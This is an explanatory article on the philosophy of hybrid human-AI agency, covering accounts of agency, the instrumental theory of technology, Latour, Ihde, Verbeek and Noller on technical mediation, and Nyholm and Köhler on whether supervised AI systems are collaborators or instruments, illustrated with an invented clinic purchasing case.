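# Hybrid human-AI agency: are AI systems tools in shared human-machine decision-making?

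## What do philosophers mean by an agent, a tool and hybrid agency?

Hybrid human-AI agency is the idea that when a person acts with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the action comes from the two together, and neither alone explains it. The topic draws on the work of philosophers of action, who ask what it is to do something rather than have it merely happen, and philosophers of technology, who ask what tools and machines are and how they affect their users. Philosophers in these fields disagree about the machine's part in a shared decision. Some hold that an AI system is a tool that serves people's purposes and has none of its own. Others describe it as a collaborator, a member of a group that acts as a unit, or an agent in its own right.

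The disagreement over whether AI systems are tools or agents is partly about words. In May 2026, philosophers and AI researchers compared what they mean by "agent" at a symposium held by the research consortium IVADO. According to the symposium's report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), AI researchers often call a system an agent without supposing that it has experiences or bears moral responsibility. Philosophers typically think of agents as members of a moral and political community. A reader who confuses the two usages may credit software with experiences or moral responsibility that its engineers never meant to claim for it.

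### AI agents, and an invented example

The AI industry uses "agent" to mean an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software or other equipment. At the symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, described such systems as performing goal-directed tasks with external tools, reasoning processes and real-time information. Newer ones coordinate several tools within one complex task. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about suppliers, while an AI agent with access to the right accounts can also place the order. Calling such a system an agent does not establish that it is one in any philosophical sense.

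In an invented case, a clinic manager tells an AI agent to cut supply costs by 10% without affecting care, and gives it access to the purchasing account. The system compares suppliers, cancels a contract and places an order with a cheaper firm. An item the clinic needs then arrives late.

| What the manager chose | What the system chose |
|---|---|
| To hand the task to an AI agent | Which suppliers to compare |
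| The target of 10% | Which contract to cancel |
| The condition that care must not suffer | What to order, and from whom |
| To let the system buy and cancel without asking first | How much risk of delay was compatible with "not affecting care" |

"Chose" in the right-hand column means only that the system settled on one option where its instructions allowed several. Nobody chose the late delivery. The last entry on the right is harder to classify, because the manager set the condition but did not define it, so the system had to interpret it before it could place any order.

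### What makes something an agent?

One influential definition comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who used it in a 2011 book to argue that companies, courts and states can be agents. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates it for AI. An agent is an entity, within some environment, that has

- representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs");
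- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

In List's example, he wants tea and believes that there is tea in the kitchen, so he goes to the kitchen. The 2011 book uses a simpler example, a robot whose goal is to keep the bottles on a table upright. When its sensors register that a bottle is on its side, this doesn't match the goal, so the robot moves over and sets the bottle up.

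The definition is functionalist, meaning that an internal state counts as a belief or a goal because of its role in the system: what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour follows. Agency can therefore run on what List calls biological, electronic or social "hardware". On this definition the clinic's system looks like an agent, because it keeps a record of prices and contracts, has a target, and acts on the purchasing account when spending does not match the target.

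Philosophers disagree about whether a system must really have such states to be an agent. Daniel Dennett proposed that a system counts as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that a system meets the three conditions, and the system might still fail to meet them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, there is no obvious obstacle to artificial agents on Dennett's approach, but it is far from obvious whether they are possible if agency requires the right internal states. Contributors to the 2026 symposium disagreed on this point. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, offered a definition very close to List and Pettit's and concluded that the threshold for agency may be lower than people assume. Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University,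 replied in effect that large language models (the systems behind current chatbots and most AI agents) have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in linguistic data.

Other accounts require more of an agent than three functional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, in which agency is the capacity to act intentionally. On this view, acting intentionally is closely connected with acting for a reason. The same act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. If you turn on the light on purpose and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did. It is less clear whether the late delivery is something the clinic manager did. The manager gave the instruction on purpose, but the delay also depended on a choice of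 supplier that the manager did not make.

How much the standard conception differs from List and Pettit's account depends on what an intention is. Davidson at first took it to consist of a desire and a suitable belief, which would make the two accounts similar, though he also thought that only creatures with language have such attitudes. Many philosophers of action now follow Michael Bratman in treating intentions as a separate kind of state with a distinct role in long-term planning. Harry Frankfurt set a higher standard for persons, who have desires about their desires and care which of them moves them to act. Some accounts build such features into agency itself. Alfred Mele replies that these accounts describe more refined forms of agency, and that a being without those forms may still act. This seems right, and it is a reason to start from the thin definition and to state when a richer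 one is being used.

Another requirement for agency is autonomy, which computer scientists and moral philosophers define differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that computer scientists tend to call a system autonomous if it can perform complex tasks by itself, in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically their own. The clinic's system may well be autonomous in the computer scientist's sense. Cossette-Lefebvre objects to calling such systems agents because they lack autonomy in the moral philosopher's sense, or something near it. On this view, an agent pursues its own ends, whereas people assign an AI system its goals. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned against putting too much weight on this difference,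 since biology and upbringing shape human goals too.

Some accounts do not require an agent to have representations. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a distinct entity that regulates its exchanges with its environment according to a goal or norm, and they tie this to metabolism, the process by which a living thing keeps itself going. By this definition a bacterium is an agent but today's AI systems are not, even if they can negotiate with suppliers. So the definitions cannot be ordered on a single scale from bacteria up to adult humans, and it is best to use "agent" without further comment only in List and Pettit's sense.

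### Minimal agents and moral agents

A dog that steals a sausage has a belief, a goal and the means to act on them, but few people think it has failed in a moral duty, even if they scold it. Dogs and small children are minimal agents, meaning agents that we cannot appropriately hold morally responsible. A moral agent, such as a typical adult, can understand moral reasons and answer for what it does.

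According to List, a moral agent can judge its options as right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and can respond to those judgements. To be responsible for a particular choice, it must also have the relevant information, or reasonable access to it, and control over which option it takes. Someone who has been brainwashed or kept in ignorance may be a moral agent and still not be fully responsible for what they do.

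None of these conditions is specific to humans. List thinks that some companies meet them, because they have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on the result. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees. He thinks an AI system could in principle meet the conditions too, although in 2021 he still saw a big gap between goal-directed behaviour in AI and moral agency. He also warns that the wish to avoid a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but nobody fittingly is, cannot by itself make a machine a moral agent. Similarly, if a hurricane does enormous damage and few people are to blame, it does not follow that the hurricane is to blame.

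Philosophers also use "minimal" in another sense, which can cause confusion. Barandiaran's "minimal agency" is the least that something needs to be an agent at all. The lowest of the three levels of agency that Sebo distinguished at the symposium is minimal in the same sense. It requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. The next level is intentional agency, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. The highest is rational agency, which requires the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. A minimal agent in the sense that concerns responsibility can be quite sophisticated. For example, a dog probably belongs on Sebo's intentional level, although it cannot be guilty of theft.

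In the clinic, the manager is a moral agent. On most philosophers' assumptions, the system is at most a minimal agent. It was instructed not to affect care, but that instruction is a constraint on purchasing, which a system can apply without understanding why a patient's treatment matters.

### The instrumental theory of technology

The view of AI as a tool comes from a much older view of artefacts in general. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, Martin Heidegger expressed that older view in two statements he thought everyone knew: technology is a means to an end, and technology is a human activity. The statements belong together because people set ends and find the means to them. Heidegger called this the instrumental and anthropological definition. He accepted that it was correct, though he became one of the best-known critics of the outlook associated with it.

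In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes the instrumental theory as the most widely accepted view of technology. It holds that technologies are neutral "tools" that stand ready to serve their users' purposes. Feenberg finds at least four ideas in the word "neutral". A tool is indifferent to the ends people pursue with it. It is also indifferent to politics, so a steam turbine is as useful in a socialist country as in a capitalist one. It rests on knowledge of causes, which holds everywhere. And people can judge it everywhere by the same standard, efficiency.

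If the means contributes no purpose, it follows naturally that praise and blame go to whoever supplied the purpose. Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates, illustrates this with the American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." One person uses a gun to rob a bank and another to enforce the law, and the difference lies in the users. On this theory, the clinic manager is responsible for the AI agent's order much as for an order form filled in by hand. The manufacturer may share the blame if the tool is defective, but the tool itself is never blamed.

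Neutrality is the weak part of the theory, and Feenberg rejects it. He gives the example of fast food, which is an efficient means of nourishment but also displaces the family dinner and its rituals, so people who choose it for convenience make a cultural choice without noticing. In the lecture he separates two questions that the instrumental theory treats together. The first is whether technology is neutral or carries values, and the second is whether people control its development or it follows laws of its own. He holds that technology carries values and that people can nevertheless control it. Feenberg is discussing the technical development of whole societies, but the distinction is also useful for thinking about one manager and one purchasing system. Someone can believe that an AI system has no purposes of its own and still accept that it may change its user's choices.

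### A tool, a hybrid action or a hybrid agent?

Three different claims about the clinic are easy to run together.

- The AI system is a tool. This is a claim about purposes: the system serves those that people gave it and has none of its own.
- The action is hybrid. This is a claim about explanation: neither the manager nor the system alone accounts for what the clinic did.
- The manager and the system form a hybrid agent. This is a claim about who acted: a single agent, with the person and the software as its parts.

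The system can be a tool while the action is hybrid. The clinic tried to save money on supplies because the manager wanted to, but the manager's instruction doesn't explain why it cancelled this contract and not another. To explain that, an investigator would have to look at how the system compared the suppliers. A full explanation needs both facts, and neither implies that the system had an aim nobody gave it. Much simpler technology shows the same pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing gives the example of a search engine, which influences what people see by ordering its results. It needs no purposes of its own to do so. Bruno Latour and Peter-Paul Verbeek have built theories of action on artefacts of this sort. The entry adds that artefacts shape what people do without determining it, since people often use them in ways the designers did not foresee.

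The two claims conflict only if someone strengthens one of them. A hybrid action involves no tools if "tool" means a neutral instrument that adds nothing to the action, and the machine is more than a tool if "hybrid" means that the purposes also come partly from the machine. The clinic's system is a borderline case because it had to determine what "without affecting care" meant in practice. A defender of the tool view can say that the system filled in a purpose it was given, while a critic can say that filling in a vague purpose is a small way of setting one.

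The claim that there is a hybrid agent is much stronger than the claim that an action is hybrid. List draws a similar distinction for groups of people. Workers who go on strike act together, and may share an intention, but the agents are still the individual workers. A firm, however, may itself be an agent. Economists explain its behaviour by treating it as a rational actor with goals, and List argues that if we cannot make sense of a collective's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, we have a provisional reason to think that the agency is real. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment fail this test, because calling them an agent would explain nothing.

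By the same test, the manager and the purchasing system are a poor candidate for a third agent, because what the manager asked for and how the system compared suppliers seem to explain the purchase fully. A clinic that had bought its supplies this way for years, with settled goals and procedures that outlasted any one manager, would be a better candidate. Even then, the software would not necessarily have purposes of its own, just as a company's accounting records may be part of how it keeps track of the world without having any purposes themselves.

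## How can an action belong to a person and a technology together?

In his test for group agency, List starts with individual people and asks whether they add up to something more. Some philosophers of technology start instead with the combination of a person and an artefact. In their view, we cannot describe what the clinic manager wants and what the software does separately and then join the two descriptions, because both the manager and the software change when the manager uses it. Bruno Latour, a French anthropologist and philosopher, gave the best-known example of this idea. He set out an early version of the argument in *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and reworked it as *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*.

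### Latour's gun

Latour begins with two slogans about guns and finds a theory of action behind each. Supporters of gun control warn that guns kill people. The National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people, the slogan Feenberg used to illustrate the instrumental theory. In the first theory, which Latour calls materialist, the gun acts through its physical makeup and can turn a law-abiding citizen into a killer. In the second, the gun is a neutral carrier of its owner's will, and a bad owner would have killed without it, only less efficiently.

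He admits that these are caricatures. No supporter of gun control thinks that a gun kills by itself. They claim that carrying one changes a person, so that someone who would merely have been angry may become a criminal. The NRA has to concede that a gun makes killing quicker and easier. The two sides still disagree about whether a gun can change what its owner is like and wants to do.

Latour then breaks the action into steps. A man is angry and wants revenge but can't take it, perhaps because he isn't strong enough. He makes a detour by picking up a gun, and the story can then continue in three ways.

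- He returns to his original goal and uses the gun to reach it. The NRA is right, and the gun is a tool.
- He drifts towards what the gun is for. The materialists are right, and the man has become the means.
- A new goal appears. He only wanted to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill.

Latour thinks the third outcome is the most common. He calls it "translation", a drift in goals that creates a new link between two things and alters both. The gun also changes, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when someone aims it at a person. Latour concludes that the actor is a "citizen-gun", rather than the man or the gun alone.

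In this story, "goal" means both a person's intention and an artefact's function. Latour says that engineers would call a nonhuman's goals its functions, and he uses the word "actant" for both people and things. A FutureLearn course on the philosophy of technology notes that his phrase "program of action" likewise covers intentions and functions without distinguishing them. A gun's function is to fire, regardless of the target. It represents nothing, so it is not an agent in List and Pettit's sense, and the new goal is the man's, which he has because he is holding a gun. The example cannot show how often people's goals shift like this, which is an empirical question.

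### Action as the work of an association

Latour also argues that people and tools can act together even when no one's goal changes. In one example, a chimpanzee wants a banana that is out of reach, finds a stick, and stops to sharpen it. According to Latour, the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together. Flying likewise takes planes, airports and ticket counters as well as people, so he rejects the headline "man flies" and writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." He concludes that action is a property of an association of actants and not of humans alone.

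He allows that we can still call one actant the prime mover, as long as we remember that the others are needed to explain the action. A defender of the tool view can accept this. The clinic's purchase involved a manager, an AI system, an account and a supplier, but the manager started it and it served the manager's purpose.

People tend to overlook the other contributions because they don't notice equipment that works. Latour's example is an overhead projector, which a lecturer hardly notices until it breaks down and repairers gather around its many parts. Similarly, the clinic's manager might see the AI agent as a single line in the budget while deliveries arrive on time. After a late delivery, the manager would discover a language model, a supplier database and a vendor's engineers, any of which might help to explain the order.

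Artefacts can also carry out a plan after the planners have left. A university that wants drivers to slow down on campus could appeal to their concern for students, or it could install a speed bump, which drivers slow down for to protect their cars' suspension. Traffic slows either way. Latour calls the use of the speed bump delegation, because the engineers have handed enforcement of the speed limit to a piece of concrete that stays there day and night. The clinic manager also delegates, but the purchasing system has to select one of several possible orders, whereas a speed bump treats every car alike.

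Latour argues that if people and things change each other in use, neither is the master. He therefore rejects two views that treat the natures of person and thing as already fixed and differ only over which is the master. In one, technology is a neutral tool that people use for their own aims. In the other, which he associates with Heidegger, technology is autonomous and follows its own destiny, and people have become its instruments.

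Latour goes further and claims that purposeful action belongs to institutions, not to objects or individual humans. He points out that a gunner without a gun is still a human but no longer a soldier. This shows that some roles require equipment, but not that wanting something does. In Latour's own story, a man wants revenge before he picks up the gun. Latour would probably reply that nobody is free of artefacts and institutions. That is true, but a person can depend on them to have purposes and still be the one who has those purposes.

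### Ihde's four relations

Latour describes people and artefacts as an outside observer would, whereas the American philosopher Don Ihde asked how technology changes its user's experience. His approach, called postphenomenology, adapts phenomenology, which studies experience from the first-person point of view. "Intentionality" is a central term in both approaches, and here it means being directed at something rather than intending to do something. For example, whenever people see or think, they see something or think about something.

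Ihde distinguished four relations between people, technologies and the world. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) applies them to someone who designs a garden on a computer with the help of a language model.

| Relation | How the user experiences the technology | Everyday example | Designing the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | As an extension of the body | Glasses | A stylus and tablet, which the user stops noticing while drawing paths |
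| Hermeneutic | As a representation to interpret | A thermometer | A slider and notes that show the garden in future seasons |
| Alterity | As a "quasi-other", something like another person | A robot | Suggestions about water filtration, made as if in conversation |
| Background | As part of the surroundings | Lighting | A simulation that adds ripples to the water without a command |

These are relations a user can have with a technology, not kinds of technology, so one computer can appear in every row. They also describe the user's experience, so the fact that a user deals with a language model as if it were another person does not show that it is one.

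Even instruments that seem transparent change what people perceive. Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, give the example of a thermal camera, which reveals where a house is losing heat but not the true colour of its front door. They add that the camera changes our perception of the house but not the house itself.

### Verbeek's three forms of "cyborg intentionality"

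The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek combines Latour's interest in action with Ihde's interest in experience. Verbeek (2008), in *Cyborg intentionality*, distinguishes three ways in which human and technological directedness can be combined:

- **Mediated intentionality.** A person is directed at the world through an artefact, as when someone reads a thermometer to find out how cold it is outside.
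- **Hybrid intentionality.** The technology merges with the body, as when surgeons implant a microchip to improve a patient's vision. Verbeek thinks that we can no longer separate the human share of the experience from the technological share.
- **Composite intentionality.** The device has a directedness of its own, and the person is directed at what it produces. A sound recorder, for example, picks up background noise that a listener in the same room would ignore.

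A device's directedness, in this sense, is its way of responding to some features of the world more than others. The photographer Wouter Hooijmans takes landscapes by starlight with exposures of several hours, so passing animals and ripples on a lake disappear and only things that last appear in the picture. The camera "selects" what lasts without caring about it. Similarly, the clinic's system might respond to prices but not to suppliers' records of late delivery. A manager who looked only at its ranking would then be directed at a version of the market in which lateness did not appear.

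Verbeek's main example of how technology affects moral decisions is ultrasound in pregnancy. Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018) explain in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* that a scan can show a foetus at the size of a newborn baby and as if it were separate from its mother. It may also indicate that the child is likely to have Down's syndrome. Parents who would once have waited for the birth now have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and refusing the scan is also a decision. Replying to his critics in a 2014 chapter of Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Verbeek stresses that nobody developed ultrasound to change decisions about abortion. The example supports his claim that the intentions of designers and users do not fully explain a technology's influence, though it does not suggest that the scanner has a view about what the parents should do.

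The same chapter describes a more disturbing case, in which doctors treated a man with Parkinson's disease by deep brain stimulation, using an implanted electrode to activate part of his brain. His symptoms improved markedly, but he began extramarital relationships, spent too much money, and was not really aware that he had changed until the doctors switched the device off, which left him bedridden again. With the device off, he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it switched on and be protected from himself. Verbeek describes the man's intentions under stimulation as the product of a hybrid entity, half human and half technology. The device changed what the man wanted, but it had no desires of its own. The hard question is which of the man's own wishes his doctors should have followed.

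Other writers in this tradition have found the category of hybrid intentionality hard to apply. According to *Embodying a translation technology*, the relation between a cochlear implant, its wearer and the world is hard to classify in Ihde's and Verbeek's terms. *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* identifies a more basic tension. Postphenomenologists hold that people and technologies make each other what they are, yet Verbeek's account of merging seems to assume that something purely human exists first and that technology affects it only later.

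### Extended human agency

Redaelli (2022), in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Verbeek's concept of composite intentionality suits AI especially well, because AI systems adapt their behaviour to their circumstances. He thinks the resulting intentionality is more than the sum of what the person and the machine contribute. He does not consider the machine morally responsible, but he argues that it plays a role in forming the human agent's responsibility.

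In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) offers a different account, in which AI extends what people do. He discusses artificial neural networks, the technology behind language models and much image recognition, and rejects four rival views of them.

| Rival view | What it claims about AI | Noller's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | It imitates human intelligence | Whether the machine imitates or really thinks matters less once we look at its part in human activities |
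| Instrumentalist | It is just a tool | This overlooks how deeply human purposes and AI are interwoven |
| Anthropomorphic | It is human-like | This treats AI as a subject |
| Indifference | It will merge with human intelligence as technology advances | AI should be connected with human purposes, which people set |

Noller doesn't think any of Ihde's relations fits AI either. AI is too much a part of everyday life to be an "other", and too important to be background. We interpret its outputs, but we also contribute to its data. Embodiment comes closest, but he regards AI as a process people take part in, not an artefact like a pair of glasses. He therefore proposes a fifth relation, the "extension relationship".

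Noller bases his argument for this relationship on purposes. An algorithm is a procedure for accomplishing a given purpose, and the texts used to train language models carry the purposes of the people who wrote them. Someone who publishes an article online may contribute to a translation program that a stranger later uses to write a letter. Noller is applying to action the extended mind thesis, which holds that thinking can take place partly outside the head. He also distinguishes an intelligence that sets its own purposes from one that receives them from something else. He says that AI is always the second kind and needs autonomous human beings to set it going, and that people are ultimately responsible for the purposes it serves.

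So although Noller rejects the view that AI is "just a tool", he accepts the tool view's central claim about purposes. He rejects the idea that AI systems are separate from their users and add nothing. His weakest step is dismissing alterity. People do talk to chatbots as if to someone else, however familiar chatbots have become, and the garden example classifies a language model's suggestions in this way. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) adds that conversational and agentic systems propose how to divide the work, and that users accept, reject or renegotiate the proposal. The clinic's system might offer to handle all orders below a certain price. If the manager agreed, their later decisions would depend on a division of labour that the manager had accepted but not devised.

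Most of these examples are limited because they involve only one person and one device. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) reports the criticism that postphenomenology largely overlooks social structures, groups and history, but argues that recent work in the field has begun to address them. In the clinic, the vendor's default settings and the hospital group's budget may affect the order as much as the manager's interaction with the screen does. Noller's account does at least include the many people whose writing was used to train the system.

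### Acting through a brain-computer interface

As Noller notes, other philosophers already use the term "hybrid agency" for people acting through neurotechnology, such as a brain-computer interface that uses AI. The device records activity in a paralysed person's brain, a machine-learning program works out which movement the person is trying to make, and a robotic arm or a wheelchair carries it out. These philosophers define hybrid agency as agency distributed across the person and the neurotechnology.

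The rival account treats the interface as a replacement part. Illness or injury has broken the causal link between intention and movement, and the device restores it. Walter Glannon, a philosopher who defends this view, says that the user and the device share control, but that the device supplements the user's mental states without taking their place.

Proponents of hybrid agency reply that an interface reorganises the whole route from intention to movement, rather than simply reading off a finished intention. The program has to learn to pick out useful signals from noisy data, while the user trains for a long time to produce signals that the program can use. The rest of the user's nervous system also adapts.

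They also draw on the sociologist Werner Rammert, who separates three aspects of an action: setting the goal, controlling how the action unfolds, and bringing about the physical effect. People usually delegate the physical effect first, but the other two can follow. A car once only moved its driver. With a navigation system, it also chooses the route and changes it when the traffic changes. A wheelchair that finds its own way to the office likewise gives its user mobility but takes over some of the planning. The user may accept this, or may come to feel that the movements are no longer their own.

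These are good reasons to doubt that a brain-computer interface is an ordinary tool like a hammer. The user and the device acquire the skill together, and an observer may be unable to tell which of them produced a particular movement. It is less clear that they also share the goal. If the user wants a drink and the program helps steer the arm to a cup, the program affects how the user gets the drink, and perhaps whether they succeed, but the user is still the one who wants it. The case would be different if the device began to influence which intentions the user formed. Defenders of hybrid agency regard this as a possible risk of more advanced devices, and something similar happened to the Parkinson's patient.

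### Does symmetry hide what is distinctive about people?

Latour writes that actants must share responsibility for action. Many philosophers think it is a mistake to describe people and artefacts in the same terms, because only people can give reasons for an act or answer for it. In the collection edited by Kroes and Verbeek, Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers point out that we do not, and should not, send a murderer's pistol to prison with him.

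Peterson and Spahn develop the objection by reconstructing Verbeek's case as an argument with three premises: artefacts actively shape people's lives, people and technologies no longer exist separately, and technologies have intentionality. The conclusion is that moral agency is distributed over people and artefacts. They reject each premise. Artefacts affect us, but the active party is whoever decides to make or sell them. Technology influences our beliefs, but so does the Pope, and his influence does not show that we no longer exist separately from him. Finally, a man-made path through an Alpine valley directs walkers one way rather than another, but it has no intentions.

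Arzroomchilar and Novotný add that a person looking through binoculars is the only one looking, since the binoculars merely affect what there is to see. They also argue that Verbeek's standard is too broad. If shaping an action were enough for a share in moral agency, trees and stones would have a share too, since trees in a dense forest make a walker change direction and a sharp stone can serve a would-be killer as well as a gun can.

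Latour and Verbeek answer the charge of symmetry differently. For Latour, symmetry is a starting point for research. He wants to trace how people and things exchange abilities before deciding which are subjects and which are objects, and he allows that the inquiry may end with that distinction. He denies that he wants to treat humans like objects or extend subjectivity to things. His approach is a reasonable way to study an accident, because an investigator who assumes that only people matter may not look at the equipment. But it leaves open what the investigator should conclude about responsibility.

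Verbeek gives up symmetry altogether. He says we should distinguish people from things without separating them, and that things are not moral agents in themselves. A pistol can help shape a moral decision, but it cannot be blamed, and its influence excuses no one. Verbeek understands freedom as the ability to take a stand on the influences that shape us, not as their absence. Parents can decide how to respond to a scan, and designers can try to anticipate what a device will do to its users. He concludes that seeing how technology affects our choices makes us more responsible.

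This is a good answer to the point about prison, but it concedes most of what the critics wanted, because in Verbeek's account only people take responsibility. He is less convincing about moral reasoning, which Illies and Meijers also require for moral agency. In a note to the same chapter, Verbeek suggests that moral reasoning, too, results from an interplay between humans and things. People do reason with the help of notes, scans and computers, but it doesn't follow that these aids have reasons. Arzroomchilar and Novotný doubt that his framework can support the distinction he now draws, because he so often describes people and artefacts as inseparable.

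Some of the remaining disagreement is about words. Peterson and Spahn hold only a "weak" neutrality thesis, which says that artefacts are never moral agents and never responsible, but can affect whether an action is right or wrong. If a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, for example, it matters a great deal whether there is a bomb inside. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, proposes calling artefacts moral factors, which would preserve most of Verbeek's observations without describing a scanner as part of a moral agent. This vocabulary seems better because it lets us study a technology's influence without implying that the technology could be responsible for anything.

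AI complicates the objection because the clinic's AI agent, unlike a pistol, can produce a paragraph explaining why it cancelled a contract. A critic therefore has to argue that giving a reason involves more than producing a suitable text, for instance being able to recognise that the reason was bad and to accept blame for acting on it.

### Changing a goal and having one

The examples of the gun, the scan and the brain implant show that technology can change what people want or what they have to decide, sometimes in ways nobody planned. This refutes the claim that artefacts are neutral, if "neutral" means that they add nothing to an action.

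A technology can change what a person does without having goals of its own. Bad weather can make a walker give up on a summit and head for a café, but the weather has no goals. Many artefacts, unlike weather, have a function that people gave them by design or use. But having a function does not amount to having a goal, and guns and ultrasound scanners are not agents in List and Pettit's sense.

The clinic's system arguably is one. But that depends on how the system works, whereas theories of technical mediation would apply in the same way to a printed price list. Arzroomchilar and Novotný similarly complain that Verbeek leaves no room to distinguish a knife from an autonomous car. We can't use theories that attribute a share of agency to every artefact to decide whether AI systems have a special claim to it. For that we need to look at what a particular system can do, who set its goals, and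 whether it could have any others.

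## Is a supervised AI system a collaborator or an instrument?

Self-driving cars and military robots represent their surroundings and act on goals, so they fit List and Pettit's definition of an agent better than a gun or an ultrasound scanner does. Many ethicists write as if such machines made decisions on their own. Some, including Robert Sparrow, infer that nobody may be responsible for the harm the machines do. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) agrees that the machines are agents but argues that they collaborate with the people who start, supervise and manage what they do, rather than acting alone.

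The philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts most of Nyholm's description of the machines but rejects his conclusion. In Köhler's view, a passenger in a self-driving car uses it as an instrument, much as a police officer uses a dog. He considers the car a modest kind of agent but doesn't think it and the passenger act together. Both philosophers hold people responsible for what the machine does, but for different reasons.

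### Nyholm's ladder of agency

Nyholm distinguishes kinds of agency by what an agent can do within some limited domain, such as traffic.

| Kind of agency | What the agent can do | Self-driving car | Small child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal on the basis of representations of its surroundings | Yes | Yes |
| Principled | Pursue the goal within rules about what to do and what not to do | Yes | Yes |
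| Supervised and deferential | Do all this under an authority who can stop it or take over | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible | Understand criticism of what it does, and defend or change its conduct in response | No | No |

List and Pettit's bottle robot would have basic agency. A footballer who tries to score within the rules has principled agency, and the referee's presence makes that agency supervised. Responsible agency puts people on a more equal footing, because someone who has it can answer a critic by appealing to principles that the critic might accept. A self-driving car can follow traffic rules on the way to its destination, and its passenger or engineers can intervene, but it can't answer a critic this way.

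By the same reasoning, the clinic's purchasing system has supervised agency, since the manager can withdraw its access to the account. Nyholm also counts engineers who monitor a car and update its software as supervisors, so nobody has to be watching when the machine acts. This notion of supervision is broad enough to include the manager, who let the system buy and cancel without asking first and might discover a bad order only when the delivery failed to arrive.

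### Who set the goal?

Nyholm decides whether a supervised agent acts alone or collaborates by asking who initiated the action. A child who plays with its toys because it wants to is acting individually, even if its parents are watching. If a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks that it does so properly, Nyholm calls this collaborative agency because the goal is the parent's, even though the child may do most of the work.

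A self-driving car resembles the child with the rake. The passenger decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules. Likewise, a military robot pursues its commanders' objectives, and they can stop using it or have engineers modify it if they are dissatisfied. Nyholm concludes that both machines take part in hierarchical collaborations with people. He thinks that the machines, unlike a small child, can't also act independently.

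He illustrates responsibility with a bank robbery in which an adult persuades a child to help. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only moral agent involved. A person can therefore be responsible for a joint project even if a partner who cannot be blamed does nearly all of it.

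Nyholm applies this to two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted part of the responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had not spotted, and the man in the car died. Tesla said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks each response can make sense, depending on who supervises the car. If a driver is actively supervising and would take over when necessary, the driver is responsible. If the makers monitor the car and keep updating it to match their judgement of how it should drive, the main responsibility is theirs.

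Nyholm also denies that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine controlled by a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, even if they could not have predicted it. He accepts that a responsibility gap could arise if people lost control of a robot altogether, or if one appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere. But he thinks we should not use such cases to judge machines that we can stop and update.

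The weak point in this account is the test of who set the goal. People often work towards someone else's goal under supervision without fully collaborating. *The AI-Stance*, by Strasser and Wilby, gives the example of two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint, closely supervised and pursuing a goal the other set. Conversely, if a friend suggests a walk and you agree, you walk together even though the idea was your friend's and nobody is supervising. Whether two agents act together seems to depend on what each intends.

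### What does acting together require?

Köhler's objection centres on intention. Two people who go for a walk together may move in the same way as two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Philosophers call the first case joint action, and Köhler says all accounts of it require a shared intention. Some accounts exclude AI systems immediately. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention take on commitments that oblige them to each other, and Köhler argues that only moral agents can have such obligations. John Searle holds that joint action depends on "we-intentions", which he regards as a basic biological phenomenon.

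That leaves the account by Michael Bratman, which Köhler considers Nyholm's best chance, because it builds shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. According to Bratman, two people share an intention to cook dinner if they meet three conditions:

1. Each intends that the two of them cook dinner.
2. Each intends that they do so because they both have this intention, and by way of subplans that mesh. Subplans are the details, such as who chops and who stirs, and they mesh if the two people could carry them all out.
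3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

*Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) explains why the account needs each part. If I intend only to make a side dish and you intend only to bake a cake, neither of us is under any pressure to cook the main course, so we must each intend the whole dinner. But I could fulfil that intention by grabbing your hands and chopping the vegetables with them, so I must also intend that we cook because of your intention. Even then, I might secretly put wine in place of the water you meant to pour into the pan. You would help cook the dinner, but not in the way you had planned, so we must also intend our subplans to mesh.

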